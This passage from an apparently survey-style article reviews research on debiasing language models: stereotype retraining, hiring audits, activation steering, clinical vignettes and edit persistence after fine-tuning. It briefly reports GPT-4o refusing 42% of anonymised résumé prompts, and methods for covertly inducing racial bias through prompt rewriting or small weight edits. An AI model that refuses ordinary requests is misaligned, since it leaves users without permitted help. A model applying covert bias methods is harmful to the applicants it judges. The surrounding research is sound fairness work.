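| German Credit | 0.130 → 0.240 | 0.221 → 0.167 | 0.214 → 0.109 |

Unfairness fell in eight of the nine cases, but by only 4% to 11% on the two large datasets, even though retraining had removed 85% to 93% of the stereotype gap. On Adult, the simple difference between men's and women's rates of "yes" predictions changed even less, from 31–34 points to 30–33. The changes on German Credit were larger in both directions, as one would expect with so few people, and Llama's unfairness nearly doubled there.

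Arzaghi and colleagues also compared the model's accuracy for men and women. Across all three measures, the fine-tuned models became fairer in 23 of 27 comparisons. Two of the four exceptions were other Llama results, on rates of "yes" for German Credit and on accuracy for Adult. A third was Gemma's accuracy gap on German Credit, which grew very slightly. When the simple classifier used the models' activations, 24 of 27 comparisons improved, and the exceptions were all three measures for Gemma on German Credit. Gemma also had the largest gain, with its accuracy gap on ACS Employment falling from 0.199 to 0.104.

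The statistical test behind the main claim counts how many results improved, not by how much. If each of the nine results were equally likely to improve or worsen, at least eight would improve about 2% of the time. This is the p-value of 0.019 that the researchers report for equalised odds and for rates of "yes". For accuracy, seven of nine improved, which was not significant, although the researchers write at one point that all three measures were. The nine results are also not independent, because they come from three models tested on the same three datasets.

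The change in stereotypes may not have made the difference, because any extra retraining alters a model's weights and may affect how it later learns a task. The versions of Gemma and Phi that had swung to the opposite stereotype would have been a good test of this. The causal claim would be much stronger if their predictions had shifted towards men or women to match, but the researchers tested those versions only on the stereotype questions.

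The results also give no evidence that a larger fall in the bias score brings a larger gain in fairness. Phi's score fell the least on all three bias tests, yet its equalised odds improved the most on every task. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and Arzaghi and colleagues say their experiments do not establish a direct or steadily increasing relationship between bias scores and fairness.

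These fairness metrics also measure something different from a matched-pair test. In the ACS Employment data, 51% of the men and 41% of the women had jobs, so a model that made no mistakes would still predict employment 10 points more often for men. Changing only the stated sex in each record would have shown more directly whether gender affected the prediction.

For comparison, the researchers tried a fix aimed at the task itself, adding a copy of every training record with the gender swapped. For Phi on Adult, this worked better than reducing stereotypes, lowering equalised odds to 0.305 compared with 0.362. For Gemma on the same task, the swapped records changed nothing, while reducing stereotypes lowered equalised odds from 0.315 to 0.280.

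The gains are small, but at least some of them seem to have remained after fine-tuning. This is more encouraging than what Steed and colleagues reported for older models, where erasing a gender direction before fine-tuning left the gaps almost unchanged.

### Which way do the gaps run now?

How much an edit can achieve depends on how biased the original model is, and recent audits find mostly small gaps. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 unedited models on about 6,000 real American job advertisements. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented candidates who were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name.

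The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White candidates by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. The racial gap is slightly larger than the 1.6 points that a large field experiment found among Fortune 500 employers. Every model released since 2024 had either no significant racial gap or one that favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.0 points in Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the newer models favoured women, including Claude 3 Haiku by 5.8 points.

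GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender. Its racial gap was 0.14 points, and with so many pairs, the 95% interval would extend only about half a point either way even if names had flipped as many of its decisions as in any of the other newer models. These results agree with Abdullah X's surname study, in which most recent models' decisions barely depended on the name.

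In Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was only 3 points, but changing the name changed the outcome in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. About 2,180 of these changes favoured the Black candidate and 1,460 the White candidate, so most of them cancelled out. The prompts also didn't describe company culture or demand high selectivity. Karvonen and Marks found much larger gaps when they added such details, so the audit may understate the bias in actual use.

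Bias benchmarks mostly measure stereotypes that disadvantage women and minorities, but most of the significant gaps in newer models favour women and Black candidates. Weakening a stereotype about women might not reduce a preference for them, and could even increase it. An edit that removes information about gender should shrink a gender gap whichever group it favours.

The preference for women extends beyond American résumés. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, with prompts in Japanese. Candidates with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale than the same candidates with male names, though the difference was not significant in Llama 3.3 70B. Telling the models to ignore gender did not meaningfully change the gap, which supports what Karvonen and Marks found about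 prompts.

Removing the names nearly eliminated the difference. This is much simpler than an internal edit, and it works for commercial models whose activations customers can't change. But GPT-4o unexpectedly refused to answer 42% of the prompts in which a placeholder had replaced the name.

Removing names from résumés does not hide a candidate's ethnicity when other details reveal it. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 models on résumés written for jobs in Singapore. The résumés omitted names but listed languages, hobbies, volunteering and other activities typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. Models could identify a candidate's ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages.

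Here the models generally favoured Chinese and Caucasian candidates over Malay and Indian ones, and Chinese men most often ranked first. When each model compared these résumés with a version that left out the personal details, the most successful group won about 6.5 points more often than the least successful group, on average. Asking the models for reasons raised this gap to 7.2 points, although the effect varied between models. Some activities may have looked relevant to the job, such as a robotics club when the employer was an engineering firm. But in a smaller test with four models, the résumés differed only in the language listed, which none of the jobs required, and the Chinese version still won most often.

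An internal edit might help in such cases, since the one Karvonen and Marks built from names also worked when only a candidate's college signalled race. But its race direction separates Black from White Americans, so there is no reason to expect it to remove a preference for Chinese over Malay candidates. That would require finding new directions and testing them on local résumés.

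## Do they change longer written answers, and does the effect last?

The hiring experiments ended in a "Yes" or a "No", which a program can count. People also ask language models for reference letters, stories and advice, where bias may appear in who is included, what those people do, the tone of the text, or how much help the reader gets. For example, a model might write equally warm letters for two candidates but praise the woman's kindness and the man's research, and there is no answer key for deciding whether that difference is a fault.

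Researchers can also measure many features of long text, which raises the chance of finding a difference by luck. Suppose a team compares letters for men and women on ten unrelated features, such as length or the number of words about ability, and tests each at the 5% level. If the letters don't differ, at least one test will still give a significant result about 40% of the time, because 1 − 0.95¹⁰ is 0.40. A model may also write a different letter each time, so researchers need to run each prompt many times. A score that counts only harmful content will improve if the model writes less or writes nonsense.

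These difficulties may explain why so many debiasing studies test only on benchmarks. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four methods to ten models and evaluated them all on StereoSet. *BiasEdit* (2025), which debiases a model by changing a small portion of its weights, used only sentence-level examples and lists this as a limitation. Four searches of the preprint server arXiv found few studies from 2025 and 2026 that scored edits on stories, reference letters, personas or clinical vignettes. The searches did not specifically target advice or dialogue, so they may have missed some studies of those.

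### Short answers without options

In *Painless Activation Steering*, Cui and Chen (2025) built steering vectors from BBQ questions that the model had answered wrongly. They recorded the model's activations for each question with the correct answer, and again with the answer the model had chosen. They averaged each set of activations and used the difference between the averages as the vector. They then moved slightly beyond multiple choice by removing the options from the test questions, so the model had to answer in its own words. GPT-4o marked each answer right or wrong.

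Across two models and eight kinds of bias, two versions of steering raised the share of correct answers by 6.2 percentage points on average. The version built only from mistakes raised it by about 10 points, from 48% to 58%. The version that compared the model's right answers with its wrong ones raised it by 2.4 points.

The vectors therefore changed more than which answer letter the model chose. But the test is still very different from realistic writing. Unlike a BBQ question, a story or a reference letter has no correct answer, and stereotypes can appear in many more places. Part of the gain may also come from the model saying "can't tell" more often, as with the vectors that Siddique and colleagues trained on BBQ.

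Cui and Chen derived both edits from the same data, but the edit that succeeded on free answers used different settings from those they recommend for multiple-choice questions. For multiple choice, they advise a strength of about 1 in the middle layers, and found that very large strengths reduced accuracy. For free answers, they tried only strengths of 15 and 19, in layers 1 and 4, so they did not test the recommended settings.

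### Who appears in the text

The clearest evidence about longer text comes from clinical vignettes, which are short invented case histories. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used a sparse autoencoder on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 to find the feature that best predicted, from real hospital notes, whether a patient was Black. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. The feature responded to "African American" but also to cocaine use and incarceration.

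They then set this feature to zero while the model wrote 500 vignettes for each medical condition. For comparison, they tried adding an instruction to avoid demographics that merely reflect stereotypes. The table shows the share of vignettes about a Black patient.

| Condition | Model | No change | Instruction | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma 2 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
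| Gestational hypertension | Gemma 2 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Here an internal edit changed what a model wrote more than an instruction did. It is less clear how far the shares should fall, because fibroids and gestational hypertension are more common among Black patients, so an accurate set of vignettes would not match the general population. The researchers also chose conditions to which the feature responded strongly, which made the edit more likely to work. The count measures only who appears in the vignettes, not how the vignettes portray them.

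Ahsan and Wallace call the vignette task somewhat contrived. Removing the feature helped less in more realistic tasks, such as deciding from a patient's notes whether the patient was at risk of a condition. They conclude that this kind of edit may be only marginally effective in such tasks.

In another of their experiments, they strengthened the feature while each model judged whether patients might become belligerent. The share of patients considered at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for White patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The models gave reasons for their answers, but none mentioned race, which shows why reading a model's explanations is a poor way to score its text.

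Gender seems easier to change than race. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-7B, which made 94% of the multiple sclerosis patients in its vignettes women. They copied the activation for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male" into the last token of the disease's name, at one layer. This did not change the patient's gender at the activation's original strength, but at twice that strength or more, it made every patient in 1,000 vignettes a man. The text stayed about as fluent, judging by how well another model could predict it.

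About 76% of Americans with multiple sclerosis are women, so the edited vignettes were less accurate than the originals. The experiment shows that a small edit can control who appears in a text, but this doesn't necessarily make the text fair. Information about race was spread over more layers, and editing a single layer had a weaker effect.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes earlier work on GPT-2-XL in which an edit that turned biographies of men into biographies of women could also change the person's profession. A researcher who checked only pronouns would count the edit as a success, even if it had also changed an engineer into a nurse.

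Training has also had limited success with stories. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) asked models for "day in the life" stories about people in various occupations, after fine-tuning meant to control the balance of men and women. No method clearly did best, and all struggled. The paper's suggested explanation is that a model's associations between gender and jobs become harder to override as the text gets longer. This fits the results of Lum and colleagues, whose short test of gender and occupation predicted little about the same models' stories.

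### Less harm or less content?

An edit can remove a stereotype by making the sentence nonsensical. In *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation*, Dubey (2025) steered GPT-2 Large, a small and very old model, using the difference between its average activations for 70 neutral and 70 biased statements. The only evidence of how this affected the model's writing is three pairs of completions.

For the prompt "Women are not suitable for", the original model continued with a question about sexual harassment. The steered model wrote "recruiting Afghan, but a lot of men would be. Since 1998". The new text is less stereotyped but close to meaningless. For a prompt about what men should always do, the steered completion still had women letting men go first. Only the third pair shows a clear improvement. The original completion was about suspicion of the Muslim Brotherhood, and the steered one was about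 people learning from their work. Dubey did not score the completions, and three examples are too few to show how often steering helps or damages the text.

Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, measured a similar problem in a more recent model. Their methods change prompts, outputs or weights, which allows a comparison with activation editing. They took five strategies from Devine and colleagues' habit-breaking programme, such as imagining someone who defies a stereotype, and turned each into a three-step procedure. The model received the procedure as an instruction, learned it through fine-tuning on worked examples, or applied it when revising its own first answer.

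One test was HONEST, which checks for hurtful completions of sentences about social groups. GPT-5.5 rated 50 completions by Llama-3.1-8B for each method. It scored harm from 0 to 6, and deflection (avoiding the task) and specificity from 0 to 2.

| Method | Harm | Deflection | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.96 | 0.10 | 1.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.10 | 1.60 |
| Revision | 0.76 | 0.34 | 1.24 |
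| Instruction | 0.08 | 1.90 | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuning and revision | 0.10 | 1.94 | 0.14 |

The methods that almost eliminated harm did so largely by making the models avoid the task. Fine-tuning alone kept the answers specific, but it lowered harm by only 0.20, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 50 completions.

Fine-tuning alone lowered the same model's CrowS-Pairs score only from 65.2 to 64.2. Combining it with revision lowered the score to 49.1, close to the 50 that indicates no preference for stereotypes, but the resulting completions had almost no specific content.

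Tone can mislead in another way. In a second test, the model continued phrases such as "The woman was thought of as", and a program classified the tone of 6,000 continuations for each method. The instruction cut the share of negative continuations from 10.7% to 5.6% and raised the positive share from 45.5% to 73.5%. In the half of the prompts about respect rather than occupation, negative continuations changed as follows.

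| Group | No change | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 34.2% | 1.0% |
| White people | 11.8% | 9.0% |
| Men | 6.0% | 6.8% |
| Women | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| Gay people | 34.2% | 2.6% |
| Straight people | 36.0% | 17.6% |

The text became kinder, but the average gap across the three pairs of groups barely changed, from 8.9 points to 9.0. The gap between Black and White people shrank and changed direction, while the gap between gay and straight people grew from 1.8 points to 15. In the prompts about occupations, negative continuations rose from 0.5% to 4.5%. Raj and colleagues left fine-tuned models out of this test because the available outputs came from an earlier training set-up, so the test provides no evidence about changes to the weights.

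Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether their methods changed how the models process social cues or only made them better at producing answers that suit the benchmarks. An activation edit certainly changes the internal processing, but that doesn't guarantee fairer text, as the completions from GPT-2 Large show.

### While the edit is switched on

An edit to a model's activations works only while someone applies it, whereas an edit to its weights stays in place until further training disturbs it. The effect of either edit might also weaken during a long conversation or when the prompt changes. In people, the effects of brief interventions to reduce bias had largely faded when Lai and colleagues retested students a few days later, although nobody had tried to reverse them.

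An activation edit doesn't change the model's weights, so all the original biases return in the next conversation after the edit is switched off. This rebound is more complete than the one in people. But time alone doesn't change a model, so there is no reason to expect an edit applied to every conversation to be weaker next month.

Users may have good reasons to switch an edit off. Cui and Chen recommend disabling their vectors on any task other than the target one. Their bias vectors did little harm to general exam scores, but their vectors against flattery and false statements, sometimes applied at high strengths, lowered those scores by an average of 21 and 13 points. A company that follows this advice has to decide which tasks call for the bias edit, and any task it overlooks will run on the unedited model.

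Steering a model briefly can affect the rest of its answer. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports steering OLMo 3 7B only at the last token of a harmful request. The model began its answer with "Sorry" and completed the refusal without further steering. Each new word depends on the words already written, so a changed opening influences what follows. Steering for a short stretch kept most of the control of continuous steering and did less damage to the model's other abilities. Brief steering might also work for a story, since a plumber who is "she" in the first sentence will probably still be "she" in the last, but the experiment tested refusals rather than bias.

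### Over a long conversation

Leaving the edit on throughout a conversation creates a different problem, because the model keeps reusing activations and text that the edit has already altered. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B over 20 turns. The table gives the share of replies that expressed the intended concept fluently.

| Method | First turn | Last turn |
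|---|---|---|
| New method proposed in the paper | 93% | 80% |
| Standing instruction in the prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Best other steering method | 52% | 37% |
| Adding the difference between two averages | 36% | 10% |

The new method's effect lasted. The share of its replies expressing the concept rose from 95% to 98%, so the overall decline happened because the replies became less fluent. The last method in the table, the most common form of steering, collapsed because the model began repeating itself. The instruction caused no such damage, but the model followed it less and less.

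The effect of another method did fade. *DIAL* (2026) found that its trained form of steering worked less well in ten-turn conversations than when the model received the same requests one at a time. By the tenth turn, its score was about half that of a version that had also trained on long contexts. This is closer to the fading seen in people, although the likely cause is the growing amount of text rather than a return to old habits.

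Both studies used general concepts rather than bias. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a test that researchers could adapt to bias. A steered copy of Llama-3.3-70B plays the assistant and an unsteered copy plays the user, for five turns when testing honesty and ten when testing compassion. The researchers also track how often the assistant repeats itself and compare this with an unsteered conversation, since some repetition is normal in longer conversations.

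The affine edit that Karvonen and Marks used might work better in longer answers than adding a vector, because it fixes the activation's component along the edited direction, so the effect can't build up in the same way. But they tested it only on single decisions.

An edit can also stop working when the prompt changes. Karvonen and Marks's edit worked with prompts for different employers, but Nguyen and Tan's edit to a race subspace failed on a prompt with a bulleted list.

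### After more training

An edit to a model's weights doesn't have to be reapplied each time the model is used, but developers often fine-tune a model again for a new purpose. Most of the evidence on whether edits survive this concerns edited facts. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, changed between 100 and 10,000 facts in several models, then fine-tuned the models on other questions and checked whether they still gave the edited answers.

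The results varied greatly with the model and the method. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3.1 with a method called MEND, the edits' success rate fell from 82% before fine-tuning to 63% after it. With AlphaEdit on Llama 2, it fell from 93% to 50%. With MEMIT on the much older GPT-J, it stayed at 99% when the researchers fine-tuned all the model's weights. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's changes are fragile because the method places them where they interfere least with the model's existing knowledge, so fine-tuning can overwrite them without making the model worse at its new task.

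Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that fine-tuned models forget edited facts much more readily than facts they learned in pretraining. If edits against bias behave the same way, fine-tuning would tend to remove the correction and leave the stereotype, which the model learned in pretraining. They also found that edits survive better if developers freeze the layers that hold them, which may be a practical way to protect a debiased model.

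A stereotype is spread over far more text than a single fact, so the comparison between them may not hold. One direct test of debiasing edits used an image generator. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) edited Stable Diffusion to show a better balance of men and women in six professions, then fine-tuned it in four ways. All four weakened the effect in every profession, though by different amounts.

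The evidence from language models is a little more encouraging. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that its debiasing transfers between variants of a model, and cites this as evidence that biases from pretraining persist through fine-tuning in much the same form. Developers might therefore be able to reapply the same correction after each round of training if it doesn't survive. Some of the small fairness gains that Arzaghi and colleagues found seem to have survived fine-tuning.

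Fine-tuning can also introduce discrimination. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on 1,000 examples about subjects such as animal breeding, where choosing by sex is normal. They then asked the models about equality between people, including fairness at work. The share of answers that another model judged misaligned rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%.

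Broader safety tests barely detected the change. In Llama-3-8B, misaligned answers about gender equality rose from 3.4% to 51.1%, while the rate on one general test stayed at 0.4%. Bakman and colleagues could prevent the problem by adding good examples about the affected subject to the training data. In a parallel experiment on privacy, adding general safety examples did not reliably help. A developer who debiases a model and later fine-tunes it would therefore need to repeat the specific bias tests, even if the new data look harmless and the usual safety scores are unchanged.

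The closest thing a model has to a person's everyday surroundings is the text it trains on next. The early models that Kaneko and colleagues studied relearned bias from task data, which resembles the rebound that the "bias of crowds" view describes in people. But a model can also lose a correction, or acquire a new bias, without further training on biased text. Edited facts can disappear after training on unrelated questions, and the models that learned about animal breeding became less fair to people even though that training included no biased statements about them.

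## Why can a bias score fall while behaviour stays the same?

When Arzaghi and colleagues retrained three models to even out stereotypes, most of the stereotype gap disappeared, but unfairness on their two large prediction tasks fell only slightly. A mismatch like this could have several causes, which call for different responses. Researchers need a better test if the benchmark is flawed, or a better edit if the first one missed some of the gender information, but neither if the model's decisions were never biased.

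Suppose an edit halves a model's BBQ bias score, but the rates at which the model invites men and women to interview don't change. Further experiments on the same model can show why.

### The model stops answering

An edit can lower the BBQ score for ambiguous questions just by making the model choose "can't be determined" more often. The employer's yes-or-no question doesn't include that option.

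*Beyond Bias Scores* measured how often this happens when researchers remove a stereotype direction from a model's activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, BBQ's ambiguous score fell in all 11 categories. Dividing each score by the share of questions where the model named someone shows how far those answers lean towards the stereotype, where 0 means they favour neither side.

| Category | Ambiguous score | Questions answered | Lean of the answers |
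|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 0.373 → 0.020 | 89% → 54% | 0.42 → 0.04 |
| Age | 0.344 → 0.101 | 98% → 65% | 0.35 → 0.15 |
| Religion | 0.075 → 0.072 | 85% → 49% | 0.09 → 0.15 |

For socioeconomic status, the lean towards stereotypes almost disappeared. For age, about half of the fall came from answering fewer questions, which would have lowered the score to 0.23 by itself. For religion, the model answered far fewer questions, but its answers leaned further towards stereotypes, so the score hardly changed.

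The edit also made the model abstain when it shouldn't. On 1,500 questions whose answers were in the passage, it switched 20.8% of the responses to "unknown". An instruction to abstain can produce a similar improvement without any edit. On the age questions, the instruction cut the share of stereotyped answers from 52% to 32%.

These figures come from a harsh setting that also badly damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Across 99 combinations of model and setting, the answer rate accounted for more than half of the change in only 17%. The ambiguous score can also miss a real change in behaviour. In Llama-3.2-3B, it didn't move in any of six categories, while the lean on answerable questions fell in all six.

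Removing the option to abstain tests this explanation. When the scoring ignored "unknown" and compared only the other two answers, the edited Qwen model still moved away from stereotypes in nine of the 11 categories. It moved towards them for race and ethnicity, and showed no significant change for age. Abstention therefore explained only part of the improvement, even in this harsh setting. If the improvement in the employer's model vanished under the same test, abstention would explain it.

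Ordinary training can have the same effect as an edit. In *Bias Similarity Measurement*, Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026) compared 30 models on more than a million prompts and found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, mainly makes models abstain. *Silenced Biases* describes a benchmark that uses steering to reduce refusals and reveal the preferences behind them.

Survey researchers treat answer format as part of the measuring instrument, and *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to bias tests. Format also affects realistic tasks. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose between two candidates with identical qualifications, and all six favoured whichever candidate came first. When the researchers averaged over both orders, the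 models leaned towards the candidate from the marginalised group. A hiring test that always lists the White man first could therefore show a bias in the wrong direction, or hide the effect of an edit.

### The information survives elsewhere

An edit can remove gender from one part of a model and leave it in another. Similarly, Gonen and Goldberg found that stereotyped clusters remained after a gender direction was removed. In a current model, later layers can also draw on earlier tokens. If an edit changes only the model's representation of the last token in a prompt, the next layer may recover the applicant's gender from their name earlier in the prompt.

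Nguyen and Tan found signs of race at more than one token. Swaps between applicants worked best at the last token of the prompt, the only place where they made their debiasing edit. But swaps at the last token of the name also produced the intended answer up to 66% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They also point out that disturbing part of a race subspace may be enough to reduce bias, while a successful swap has to capture race much more exactly. A modest reduction in bias is therefore weak evidence that an edit has found all the relevant information.

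To test this explanation, researchers can train new classifiers, including non-linear ones, on the edited model's activations at other tokens and in later layers. If these classifiers still detect gender, researchers can extend the edit to those places and run the hiring task again. This second step is needed because the model may not use everything a classifier can detect. If the wider edit closes the gap and random edits of the same size don't, the gender information that survived the first edit probably caused the gap.

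Even then, the experiment would not show exactly where the model stores gender, because an edit that succeeds at one place may succeed at many others. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at randomly chosen places in a model and found that it could work as well as retraining the whole model.

### The information is readable but unused

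A classifier may recover gender from activations that do not affect the model's decision. Erasing that information will lower any score that depends on it but leave the decision unchanged.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues demonstrated the general point with grammar in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear classifier to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from BERT's activations. Then they erased the property with Iterative Nullspace Projection and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. For comparison, they separately erased as many random directions as the method had removed. Before any erasure, BERT was right 94% of the time.

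| Property | Accuracy of the classifier | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest answer | BERT after erasing the property | BERT after erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A classifier was quite good at detecting where phrases begin, but erasing this information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Across six properties, a small sample, how easily a classifier could detect a property had almost no correlation with how much BERT's predictions worsened when that property was erased.

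In this version of the test, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, while erasing random directions lowered it by 0.25. A model can evidently use information in one task and ignore it in another, so a bias benchmark may depend on a gender representation that the hiring task doesn't use.

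*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, by Keren Fuentes and Aaron Mueller, reports a similar separation in how models respond to people. They found a direction for expertise by taking the difference between the average activations for sentences in which someone claims long experience of a subject and those in which someone admits to being a beginner. They then had three models answer work questions from users who mentioned their race, gender, income or another characteristic, and measured the component of the models' activations along that direction.

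Changing only the user's group shifted this expertise score. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, it was higher for users who described themselves as White or Black than for those who described themselves as Hispanic or Asian. But the reading level of the answers, estimated from sentence length and word difficulty, barely changed with race or gender, though it did differ between high-income and low-income users. Reading level is a narrow measure of behaviour, because it would not detect an answer that was just as complex but more patronising.

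Fuentes and Mueller next steered along the expertise direction while the models screened 111 résumés, each under four names. The table shows the share of candidates the models chose to hire.

| Model | Steered towards novice | No steering | Steered towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

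Steering along the direction clearly affects hiring decisions, but without steering, hiring rates barely differed by race or gender, ranging from 46.8% to 50.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

The paper's main text presents this as a case where internal signals differ between groups while decisions don't, but its appendix reports no significant group differences in the expertise scores for the hiring task. In Gemma-2-2B, the averages for the four groups all lie between 34.9 and 35.1. The evidence that internal signals differ between groups comes from the work questions, while the evidence that they can affect decisions comes from the résumés, so the study doesn't show both in the same task.

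### Why a powerful direction may not matter in ordinary use

The effect of a name depends on how far it moves the activations, as well as on what happens when a researcher pushes them much further. Similarly, a drug that kills at fifty times the normal dose may do nothing at the normal dose.

Steering Gemma-2-2B towards "expert" added five times the difference between its activations on the expert and novice sentences, and raised the hiring rate by 25 points. If changing a candidate's name shifted the activation by 2% of that difference, and effects were proportional to the size of the shift, the name would change the hiring rate by 25 × 0.02 / 5, or 0.1 points. The effects may not be proportional, because a large shift can take a model past a threshold that a small one doesn't reach.

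Steering Llama-3-8B towards "novice" cut its hiring rate by more than half. But without steering, the candidates it rejected had slightly higher expertise scores than the ones it accepted. Its unsteered decisions seem to depend on something other than expertise, and Fuentes and Mueller suggest adaptability and teamwork.

The same problem affects a study of mortgage applications, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026). Tripathy and Buckmann gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of invented applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. They found no racial gap in approvals, but the average difference between the model's internal representations of the paired applications grew from layer to layer. When they added this difference back at sensitive layers, nearly all the decisions reversed in some conditions.

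The interventions added between five and 40 times the average difference. Changing the name in the matched pairs had already produced a difference of that average size, with no detectable effect on approvals.

Tripathy and Buckmann are more concerned with what might happen if conditions change. They found that another language model could rewrite the prompt to produce bias against Black applicants without openly asking for it. Fine-tuning fewer than 6,000 numbers in a single layer also made the model consistently biased. These results are a good reason to look inside a model that appears fair. Karvonen and Marks found hiring gaps when they added ordinary company details, which suggests that a harmless-looking change to the prompt can be enough to bring out bias.

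Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, address the objection about dose more directly. They scaled their steering to the range measured in a model on texts with varying amounts of gendered language. In simulated court cases, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis, steering often showed that the model's outputs depended substantially on group membership, even when changing words in the input had little effect. They argue that a name or pronoun conveys only part of what a model associates with gender. A different way of altering the inputs confirmed some of the bias that the usual method had missed.

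That is the strongest argument for auditing models by steering. But their method deliberately captures stereotyped traits and occupations as well as gender, so it may change more about an applicant than their gender. The range across many texts may also be wider than the difference between two loan applications. However, they report that steering had little effect on other information relevant to the task.

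A more decisive test would replace the component's value for one name with its exact value for the other. If gender is readable at that point but the swap changes no decisions, the model doesn't use it there for this task. Repeating the test at half, twice and five times the natural difference would show whether a larger change has an effect that the natural one doesn't.

### The evidence outweighs the association

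A model may use an association but give it too little weight to change most decisions. Suppose being male adds 0.4 to the log-odds of an interview (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Yes" to the probability of "No"). This would raise a borderline applicant's chance from 50% to about 60%, but the same increase would raise a strong applicant's chance only from 98.2% to 98.8%.

Good evidence can also weaken the association itself. When users in Fuentes and Mueller's study mentioned a relevant occupation as well as their race or gender, the differences in expertise scores between groups generally shrank in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B but often grew in Gemma-2-9B. Detailed evidence may also be why surnames mattered so little in Abdullah X's study.

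Researchers can test this by gradually removing evidence from the applications or by focusing on borderline cases. If the evidence was outweighing the association, a gender gap should appear, and the edit should then close it. No gap should appear if the model doesn't use gender.

Log-odds can reveal an influence too small to change a decision. Tripathy and Buckmann measured the model's log-odds of approving versus denying each mortgage, and found no racial gap there either. In that task, the usual effect of a name seems to have been missing or cancelled out, rather than too weak to change the decision.

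### There was little bias to remove

An edit can't shrink a hiring gap that is already close to zero, as GPT-5.4-mini's was in the audit by Gao and colleagues. There is also little room for a gap when a model accepts nearly every candidate, as Llama-3-8B did, with a hiring rate of about 95% for each kind of name.

This explains why an edit had no effect, but not why the model was fair before the edit. The model might not have used gender, or the evidence might have outweighed gender.

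Researchers also need enough data to show that a gap between groups is small. Fuentes and Mueller had 111 résumés for each group. If changing the name altered one decision in ten, the 90% interval for the gap would extend about 5 percentage points either way. That is far too wide for an equivalence test with a 2-point margin, so it is unclear whether the models they tested had almost no bias or moderate bias.

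The remedy is to measure the gap precisely before editing, along with how often changing the name flips the decision, and then find a prompt that does produce a gap, as Karvonen and Marks did. If an edit fails to close a clear gap, a lack of bias can't be the reason.

### Can removing group information do harm?

Some researchers argue that models need to recognise race to avoid racial bias. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the original Llama 3 70B with its aligned version, which was trained further to be helpful and safe. They asked both models to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". A model with no preference would link "black" with the negative word half the time. The original model did so 64.1% of the time and the aligned one 91.4%. Yet when they asked directly whether such links were right, agreement fell from 49.6% in the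 original model to 8.1% in the aligned one.

Researchers suspected that the aligned model treated "black" and "white" as colours, so its training against racial bias had no effect. To test this, they copied activations from prompts containing these words into a question about whether a word referred to race or colour. In the smaller Llama 3 8B, activations from the aligned version favoured colour, while those from the original version favoured neither meaning.

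The researchers then made the aligned 8B model represent race more strongly. Replacing its activations for "black" and "white" with ones from a prompt that was clearly about race reduced the share of biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treated the words as racial terms reduced it to 42.4%. When they fine-tuned only the early layers, the share of biased answers on BBQ questions about race also fell, from 46.5% to 26.4%. These interventions added information about race, whereas most debiasing edits remove it.

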